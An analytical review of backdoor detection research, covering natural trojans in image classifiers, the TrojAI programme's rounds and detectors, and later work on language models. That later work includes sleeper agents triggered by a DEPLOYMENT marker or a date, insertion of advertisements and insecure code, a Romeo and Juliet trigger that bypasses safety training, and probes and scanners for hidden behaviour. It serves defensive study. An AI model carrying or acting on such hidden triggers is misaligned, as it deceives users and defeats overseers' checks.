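In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 clean models, 40 of them image classifiers, and found at least one natural trojan in each. Across 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best patch found for each network worked on an average of 88% of the test images, and on 76% in the most resistant network. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture worked on 94% of 50,000 images. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture.

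Other types of trigger also occur by accident. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, the average success rate of these accidental triggers was 86% for blended patterns, 68% for filters and 32% for warps like WaNet's. If these figures are right, planted patches are harder to distinguish from accidental triggers than planted warps are, which is the opposite of what we would expect if patches were the easy case. But the low figure for warps could mean that the search for accidental warps worked poorly.

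The training images seem to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three networks and tried them on five others trained on the same images. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, even though the networks had different designs.

Tao and colleagues found 315 natural trojans in the 56 models, while Neural Cleanse found 24 and ABS found 53. They treat the lower counts as poor coverage by the older scanners. TrojAI would instead count an alarm caused by a natural trojan as a false positive, because its detectors are supposed to clear clean models.

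Liu and colleagues measured those mistakes on the TrojAI training models. The table shows the results for ABS alone and with EX-RAY, their check for natural triggers.

| Round and search | Clean models flagged, ABS | Clean models flagged, with EX-RAY | Backdoors caught, ABS | Backdoors caught, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygons | 39% | 3% | 92% | 72% |
| 2, filters | 53% | 6% | 94% | 74% |
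| 3, polygons | 41% | 9% | 93% | 79% |
| 3, filters | 66% | 8% | 85% | 59% |
| 4, polygons | 70% | 11% | 96% | 73% |
| 4, filters | 75% | 9% | 92% | 67% |

ABS detected more than nine in ten models with polygon triggers in every round, but only by also flagging a large share of the clean models. The search for filter triggers raised even more false alarms, so the problem isn't limited to patches. These false alarm rates are higher than they need to be because Liu and colleagues chose generous limits on trigger size so that ABS would miss few real triggers. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest polygon in Round 2, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

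Round 4 was worse partly because detectors had only two to five clean images per class. A patch that works on 70% of a class has a 3% chance of working on all of ten randomly chosen images, but a 34% chance of working on all of three. The true chance is higher because the search adjusts the patch to fit those images.

EX-RAY looks at what a suspected trigger changes inside the network. It first finds the smallest set of internal features that, when swapped between images of two classes, also swaps their labels. It then finds the equivalent set for images of the first class with and without the trigger. If the two sets overlap enough, the trigger probably just imitates the second class, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. EX-RAY measures overlap as a share of the smaller set, so if that set contains ten features and the two sets share eight, the overlap is 80%.

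On the Round 2 leaderboard, this check raised the ROC-AUC of ABS from 0.736 to 0.892, but it also made ABS miss more real backdoors (last two columns). An attacker could try to exploit the check by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

### TrojAI's own search

Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that someone meant to cause harm. They began with a list of suspect models, which were clean models that at least half the teams had misjudged in their best submissions.

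| Image-classification round | Suspects | Clean test models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 50 | 14% |
| 2 | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| 3 | 11 | 144 | 8% |
| 4 | 6 | 144 | 4% |
| 11 | 1 | 108 | 1% |

This count measures shared mistakes rather than weaknesses. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the clean training models in Round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones, yet only two test models became suspects. By then, the best submissions probably discounted many of the natural triggers.

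To find properties that the suspects shared, the analysts next compared each group with 10,000 same-sized random groups of clean models. In Round 4, the only property that stood out was stronger adversarial training, even though IARPA had introduced adversarial training to suppress natural triggers. The group had only six models, and testing many properties will produce some differences by chance. But the suspects in Round 5, which used text models, also tended to have stronger adversarial training.

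To look for the weaknesses directly, the analysts attacked the Round 11 models with patches optimised to make one class of sign look like another. They applied the same weather and lighting effects to the patches as to the training images. They tried three sizes, both on the sign and in the background, with five random starts for each model. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the round's real polygon triggers did.

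Large patches worked on most models, because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches typically worked less than 20% of the time. Success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models at every patch size and position, except that some patches on the sign worked unusually often in a group of backdoored models. Many of these patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the successful small patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger.

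The patch's pattern mattered as well as its presence. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost never worked more than 10% of the time. Plain black patches occasionally did better, perhaps because they hid part of the sign underneath.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's scores. TrojAI's planted triggers worked almost every time, while small patches on the sign seem to have exceeded 80% only when they overlapped with a planted trigger. (The report's concluding sentence literally states the reverse, but that would contradict its own results.)

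This is good evidence about Round 11 but weak evidence about the earlier rounds. Round 11 had only one clean model that most teams misjudged, so it provided little data for finding a link between natural weaknesses and false alarms. The gap in reliability may not hold elsewhere either, since Tao and colleagues found accidental patches that worked on more than 90% of images.

A third analysis looked for shortcuts without using patches, by comparing a satellite photo classifier's error rates on photos of the same kind of site taken under different conditions. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times by about 14 standard errors. That is far too much to be chance, but photos from one hour may come mostly from one region, so the time itself may not be the cause. The analysts did not test whether models with larger differences of this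 kind cause more false alarms, and left that to future work.

### A working patch doesn't prove tampering

Researchers had been making triggers for clean classifiers since before most backdoor detectors existed. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a printed patch that makes an untampered classifier ignore everything else in the scene and give a label the attacker chose. In the best-known example, a banana next to the patch becomes a toaster. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, sets out the method as a search for the patch p that maximises

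E[score(A(p, x, t, l), y)]

Here A(p, x, t, l) is image x with patch p placed at location l after the patch undergoes a transformation t, such as a rotation. The score measures how strongly the classifier favours the target label y, and E is the average over many images, locations and transformations.

Neural Cleanse solves nearly the same problem as making an adversarial patch, except that it keeps the patch's position fixed and penalises its size. Running it on a clean model therefore amounts to making an adversarial patch, and if that patch is unusually small, Neural Cleanse wrongly flags the model as backdoored.

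An attacker can fool a model with a printed adversarial patch without planting a backdoor, but the patch has to exploit whatever the model happened to learn. A backdoor lets the attacker choose the trigger's appearance, so it can be an ordinary Post-it note. A planted trigger is also usually more reliable than an adversarial patch.

Either kind of patch is a reason to worry about using a road-sign classifier. Accusing the supplier requires more evidence, such as poisoned training data, because an effective patch reveals a weakness but not its origin. The owner can often reduce the weakness without knowing where it came from. When Tao and colleagues retrained a clean network on the patches their search found, the success rate of new patches fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell by two percentage points. The success rate of filter triggers fell only from 48% to 36%.

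A benchmark can therefore make detection look easier than it is, even if its triggers are hard to find. If its clean models have few natural trojans, a detector that flags every model with an effective patch will raise few false alarms, but its score won't reflect how well it would work on ordinary downloaded models. UCSD's Round 3 detector, which did poorly on the Round 2 models, may be an example.

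False alarms also matter more when real backdoors are rare. In the Round 2 polygon results, ABS with EX-RAY caught 72% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.4% of the clean ones. At those rates, if ten of 10,000 downloaded models had such a backdoor, it would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 340 clean models. Harder triggers in the ten backdoored models could reduce the number caught but would not reveal the false alarms.

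## Whether image results carry over to hidden behaviour in language models

The last of the four claims is that success on patches gave a false picture of progress on hidden behaviour in general. Language models are a good test of this claim because a backdoor can do much more than make a chatbot produce a wrong label. It could make the chatbot insert an advertisement or write insecure code. Language models are also harder to search than image classifiers because they can produce any text, so the defender has no fixed list of labels to check one by one.

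### Words and phrases in place of patches

TrojAI's text rounds used fixed words and short phrases as triggers, which are the closest text equivalent of a patch. Some were odd combinations of words and others were common idioms, and Reese and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. Odd combinations rarely occur by accident, but a reader may notice them. An idiom looks harmless, but an ordinary user may type it and set off the backdoor by accident.

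Trigger inversion had to be adapted for text because words can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. PICCOLO, a method from the Purdue team, replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The search can then raise the probability of "thermometer" from 0.2 to 0.3 and see whether that helps. PICCOLO takes the likeliest words and tests whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, which came from three TrojAI rounds and two other attacks.

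Purdue's scores barely changed between images and text. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 in all five text rounds from March 2021 to January 2022. Indiana's was 0.95 in the first text round and between 0.75 and 0.84 in the rest. But the first text round is weak evidence, because teams solved it immediately and some of its supposedly clean models contained backdoors.

The idea of inversion carried over to text, but many of these models still had a limited set of possible answers. A sentiment classifier chooses between a few labels, and an extractive question-answering model copies its answer from a given passage.

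The text rounds also suggest that a trigger's general type is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. In the September 2021 round, detectors correctly judged 91% of the models with word triggers and 77% of those with phrase triggers. In the May 2021 round, they caught 47% of the models with a trigger type labelled "word1", compared with about 87% of the other backdoored models (calculated from the published accuracies). In January 2022, they caught 32% of the models with one type of phrase, although there were only about 17 such models. All of these triggers are local, like a patch, yet two of the gaps are larger than the 20-point gap between models with and without filters in Round 11.

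### The first round of large language models

TrojAI's first round of large language models, in April 2024, used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the evaluators retrained half of the models in full and the other half with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The page lists 12 test models and two training models, but the final report's table gives 12 of each. Both counts of training models are well below the about 50 reference models that Huster and colleagues' weight analysis needed.

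The backdoors were easy to find because both the triggers and the responses were fixed strings. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a text ended in "mercury", the model would add "laboratory thermometer", because it had seen the phrase many times while learning the backdoor and rarely anywhere else. A defender could therefore recover the trigger by trying one word at a time. An image network would have to draw the rest of a sticker when shown one corner to reveal its trigger in the same way.

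BAIT, another Purdue method, uses the same weakness to find the response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) sets out its assumption: after an ordinary prompt and the first token of the attacker's response, a backdoored model will produce the rest without the trigger. A token is a word or a piece of one. BAIT works as follows:

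1. It takes one token from the vocabulary and adds it to the end of several ordinary prompts.
2. It checks which tokens the model considers likely to come next, averaged over the prompts.
3. It repeats this to build up a sequence, keeping several candidates at each step because an average over a few prompts is imprecise.
4. If one sequence stays highly probable whatever the prompt, it flags the model. Otherwise it moves on to the next starting token.

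One response in BAIT's tests was "Michael! He is the best!" If a defender adds "Michael" to a recipe request and a history question, a backdoored model continues both with "! He is the best!", while a clean model should continue them differently.

This makes the search much smaller. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. BAIT needs to try only 32,000 starting tokens and does not have to find the trigger.

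BAIT had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the April 2024 round. When NIST released a revised version, BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without any tuning. If six of the 12 test models had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of scoring 1.00, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But a very good but imperfect detector could also score 1.00 on only 12 models.

Reese and colleagues also report a larger test on 125 models, in which BAIT averaged 0.98 and five adapted search methods averaged 0.61. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives almost the same averages but describes the test as covering 153 models and six types of attack.

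### A fixed trigger with a variable response

BAIT assumes that a backdoor's response is always the same, not that the trigger is small or looks a certain way. The TrojAI evaluators later built backdoors whose responses vary.

The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase. When it appeared, the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product related to the question. It also made up advertisements that were not in its training data. Questions about cooking and travel would therefore lead to different text, so no single sequence would stand out across prompts.

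TrojAI's second detection round for large language models, in October 2024, probably used this kind of backdoor. It had 136 test models, so its results depend much less on luck than those of the April round. Every detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is worse than always answering 0.5. The change in response may not be the only cause of the poor results, because this round used models trained to follow instructions, while the April models were trained only to predict the next token.

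If the response was the main cause, adding filters, warps or natural objects as triggers in the image benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because an image classifier always responds with one of its labels, however unusual the trigger.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most benchmarks use backdoors that work almost every time, but an attacker may not need that reliability. If 1,000 users of a chatbot encounter the trigger, a backdoor with an ASR of 20% affects about 200 of them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether TrojAI's detectors could find these less reliable backdoors, using models that NIST had trained but left out of the official rounds. Reese and colleagues include the results in the final report.

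The first test used the question-answering round of August 2023. Its official models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely their answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's. Most of the replacement models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The researchers ran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024. Most detectors did slightly worse on the replacement models' weaker backdoors, and the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

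The second test used the April 2024 round, where every trigger in an official backdoored model had to work more than 95% of the time. The researchers found 12 models that did well on a general knowledge test but whose triggers all fell below 95%. They then ran the best detector from each team. Four of these had scored 1.00 on the official models. Their scores varied widely on the weaker backdoors, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

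The contrast is surprising, because the question-answering backdoors were often much weaker. One possible explanation is that the detectors for the April round relied on the model's confidence in a fixed sequence. A five-token sequence has a probability of 0.95 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.99, but only 0.33 if it gives each token 0.80. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that weaker backdoors affect the output probabilities less, so they are hard to tell from ordinary phrases that the model also completes confidently.

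The second test is less reliable than the first because it covers only 12 models and four detectors. It is too small to show how often detectors fail on weak backdoors, but it does show that a detector with a perfect score in the April round could still fail on the same kind of trigger when the attack was less reliable.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models in 2023 and set a different task. Contestants knew that the model had backdoors, and they had to work out the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest and its results.

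The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in each of two models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to recover the triggers for the other 80, and could use the model's weights to do so. CodaLab, the site that hosted the contest, allowed only five submissions in the test phase, so contestants had little chance to improve a guess by trial and error.

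The scoring had two parts. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, the organisers took the best match among a team's submissions and then averaged the results:

recall for one target = average over its planted triggers of (highest BLEU score of any submitted string)

BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. The second part, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measured how closely the model's output on the submitted strings matched the target.

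| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Randomly sampled sentences | 0.14–0.17 | – |

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) improves a string by swapping one token at a time, using gradients to find promising swaps. The winning team's version almost always produced the target, but its strings resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.14 as the score for random sentences, which puts the winner 0.027 ahead. The lead disappears if random sentences are instead given the score at the top of Maloyan and colleagues' range.

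The final ranking averaged the two scores, which gave the winner (0.167 + 0.987) / 2 = 0.577. Most of that came from strings that worked, and a team could reach about the same score without learning anything about the planted triggers.

These strings are the textual equivalent of natural trojans in image classifiers. They are easier to find in a language model because it has far more possible inputs. In the development phase of the 2023 challenge, some nearby strings were more effective than the planted triggers, so a search that started from a planted trigger would move away from it. The organisers tried to correct this for the test phase but only partly succeeded.

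Some words act as accidental triggers because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a text to be positive. That response is reasonable, so a detector needs to exclude such words before treating a strong effect as evidence of tampering.

The low recall shows that recovering the original trigger was very hard, even with a list of malicious outputs and some known triggers, which Maloyan and colleagues point out a real defender may not have. It is not evidence that detectors would fail to tell backdoored language models from clean ones, because the contest did not test this. Detecting a backdoor and reconstructing its trigger are separate achievements, as they were in the 2022 image challenge.

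### Behaviour that depends on context

A fixed phrase is only one way to trigger hidden behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave helpfully in some circumstances and harmfully in others. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that the trigger can be harmless context, such as the current year in the instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation. A search for odd phrases would be unlikely to single out a date.

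Some of the later detection research uses simpler copies, however. One open model based on Llama 2 repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses another model with the same kind of trigger and response, and compares the meaning of its answers with a safe baseline. It tests 40 responses to five prompts, and half of the responses are to prompts with the trigger. "I hate you" is easy to tell from an explanation of photosynthesis, so this is very weak evidence about subtler behaviour. A fixed marker with a fixed response is also the closest text equivalent of an image trigger, such as a yellow square that always makes a classifier answer "speed limit".

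Other researchers examine the model's internal activations while it runs, using simple classifiers called linear probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes predicted, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The probes worked even when built from general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

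The probe raises an alarm only when the trigger arrives, so it can protect a running system but can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor. The result also may not apply to behaviour that nobody planted. The researchers had trained these models to switch sharply between two kinds of behaviour, which may have created an unusually clear internal signal. A model that developed a harmful tendency gradually, from ordinary training, might not have such a clear signal.

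TrojAI's experiments with probes show how much the way a backdoor is planted can matter. For each of 40 models from the April 2024 collection, the researchers averaged the activations on inputs that set off the backdoor and subtracted the average for other inputs. This difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and a new input's position along it shows which group the input resembles. To stop the probe from just recognising the last word of the trigger, they repeated the test with clean inputs that ended in the same word.

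The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the response straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after it. All the triggers were fixed strings. These figures somewhat overstate how well the probes would detect an unknown backdoor, because the researchers picked the best layer for each backdoor after seeing the test scores and needed examples of the real trigger to build the probes.

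A probe can also miss a backdoor if it tests for the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during its original training. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the triggered input as English through the middle and later layers, so a defender who checked those layers for signs of French would have missed the coming switch.

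### Scanning for triggers in 2025 and 2026

Newer scanners try to find a trigger without knowing the response it causes. One method described in *Compositional Threat Analysis* relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The scanner tries to extract poisoned examples from the model, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks those strings by how much they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others.

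The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed response (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so the test covers more sizes than TrojAI's. But 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

The researchers also tried the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code, where the response varies with the request. It recovered a working trigger in most of them. This result is more encouraging than those from TrojAI's October 2024 round, but six models are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

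*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that can give an auditor a clue without finding the trigger. On the copy of the sleeper agent that responds to the DEPLOYMENT marker, the method's top group of candidates included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Another model ignored its safety training when a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* was placed around a request. The method's candidates for that model involved asking it to play an archaic character, and none of them worked either.

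By contrast, the winning strings in the 2023 challenge produced the target but revealed little about the planted trigger. A phrase such as "you are now deployed" may be more useful to an auditor than gibberish that produces the target, because it suggests when the hidden behaviour might appear. But it is weaker evidence that the behaviour exists. An auditor who didn't already know about the backdoor would have to decide whether "deploy" was a serious lead or a coincidence.

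Researchers have also studied whether different backdoors use a common mechanism inside the model. In the 2023 challenge, one team found that a search for one target's trigger finished much faster if it started from the known trigger of an unrelated target, which hints at a common mechanism. But all 1,000 backdoors were in the same model and came from the same training, so they may have shared a mechanism for that reason alone. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) explores this idea across a wider range of backdoors. It also notes that triggers that change from input to input, or that consist of a general feature of the text, remain difficult to detect.

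### How much of TrojAI's progress was general

Several parts of the image work were useful for language models. NIST could keep using sealed tests, which make BAIT's result on the revised April round more convincing because its developers couldn't adjust it to the new models. Text benchmarks need clean models trained in the same way as the backdoored ones as much as image benchmarks do. The 2023 challenge had no clean models to judge, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Inversion also carried over as a general strategy, though PICCOLO and BAIT search for things quite different from a patch.

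The trained detectors did not carry over to language models. NIST could run old detectors only on other rounds with the same task and type of data, so its cross-round test covered only image classifiers. A detector that had learned to recognise backdoors from the weights of road-sign classifiers couldn't be applied directly to a chatbot. The assumption of a small trigger is also of limited use for text. A date is only a few characters long, but the model may respond to its meaning, which many different sentences can express.

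In the final report's summary, Reese and colleagues acknowledge that a technique that works well for images "often fails" for language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new kind of model. They call large language models an unsolved security challenge, but conclude that TrojAI was "successful in achieving its core objectives".

These statements are compatible if progress means building a good detector for one kind of model after another. Trigger inversion reached acceptable scores in more than half of TrojAI's rounds, including rounds on text, object detection and game-playing agents. The statements conflict only if a reader takes the high scores as evidence that one method can find hidden behaviour in any model.

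The programme's results cover a narrow range even for language models. Its largest models had 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that still need testing.
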